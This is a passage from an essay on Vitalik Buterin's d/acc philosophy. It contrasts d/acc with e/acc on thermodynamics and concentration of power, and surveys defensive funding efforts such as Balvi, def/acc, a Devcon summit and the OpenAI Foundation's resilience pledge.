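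E/acc's followers base much of their confidence on thermodynamics. They hold that physical processes favor systems that capture and use more energy, and that civilization should follow this tendency by growing as fast as it can. Even if the physics is right, it does not determine what people should want, since a tumor also captures energy efficiently. Buterin's examples of the ozone layer and solar power show that people have sometimes steered technology successfully, although neither case involved rivals racing for military power.

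E/acc's better argument is that any authority strong enough to slow AI everywhere could use that strength for other purposes. Three international bodies with a switch for the world's data centers would be such an authority. Buterin shares this fear, so he prefers liability and would keep the switch for an emergency. But going faster does not prevent the concentration of power either. He argues that in a world where attack is easy, someone will eventually present themselves as everyone's protector and stay in power. He also told 80,000 Hours that a sudden lead in AI could let one actor take over.

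### What d/acc's supporters have built and funded

The earliest money came from Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose creators sent Buterin an enormous quantity of coins in 2021 without asking him. He gave a large part to CryptoRelief, a fund for India's COVID-19 emergency. In January 2022 CryptoRelief returned $100 million to him for riskier projects around the world, and this money became the basis of a second fund, Balvi.

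Buterin says Balvi requires the projects it supports to be open source. They include research on far-UVC lamps, air filtering in India and Sri Lanka, cheap rapid tests, and the vaccine developers RaDVaC and PopVax. Balvi also supported EPIWATCH, an Australian system that searches public reports for early signs of an epidemic. In 2023 Balvi gave $15 million to the University of California San Diego to study how diseases spread through the air. These projects match the program closely, but the list of grants does not show how many infections the projects have prevented.

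Entrepreneur First, a London company that helps people start businesses, adopted the idea under the name def/acc. According to 80,000 Hours, its program offered founders a 12-week stipend and a possible $250,000 investment. The American government had promised VaxGen enough money for about 3,500 such investments in return for an anthrax vaccine, which the company never delivered. A small program can tolerate many failures, which is useful when nobody knows which defenses will work. But an investor needs companies that can sell something, so the program suits security software better than clean air in public buildings.

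The idea also gained a community. In November 2024, Devcon, the main conference for Ethereum developers, included a one-day summit on d/acc. The program listed in Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) ranged from biological defense and cryptographic security to brain technology and decentralized AI. Buterin was pleased that specialists in such different fields took an interest in one another's work. This breadth is also a weakness, because longevity research and prediction markets do not obviously belong in a program for surviving attacks.

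Far more money may come from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it called AI resilience. It compared AI resilience to the cybersecurity industry that developed to protect the internet. It did not announce how it would divide the money or how quickly it would spend it. If a tenth went to resilience, that would be 25 times what Balvi started with.

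The foundation's commitment fits Kurzweil's strategy better than Buterin's. It would pay for defenses on a scale that open-source donors cannot match, and the foundation has unusually good information about what its own models can do. But most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so the budget for defense depends on the success of a company building some of the most dangerous systems. The foundation also decides which threats to fund, and people who distrust OpenAI have no say.
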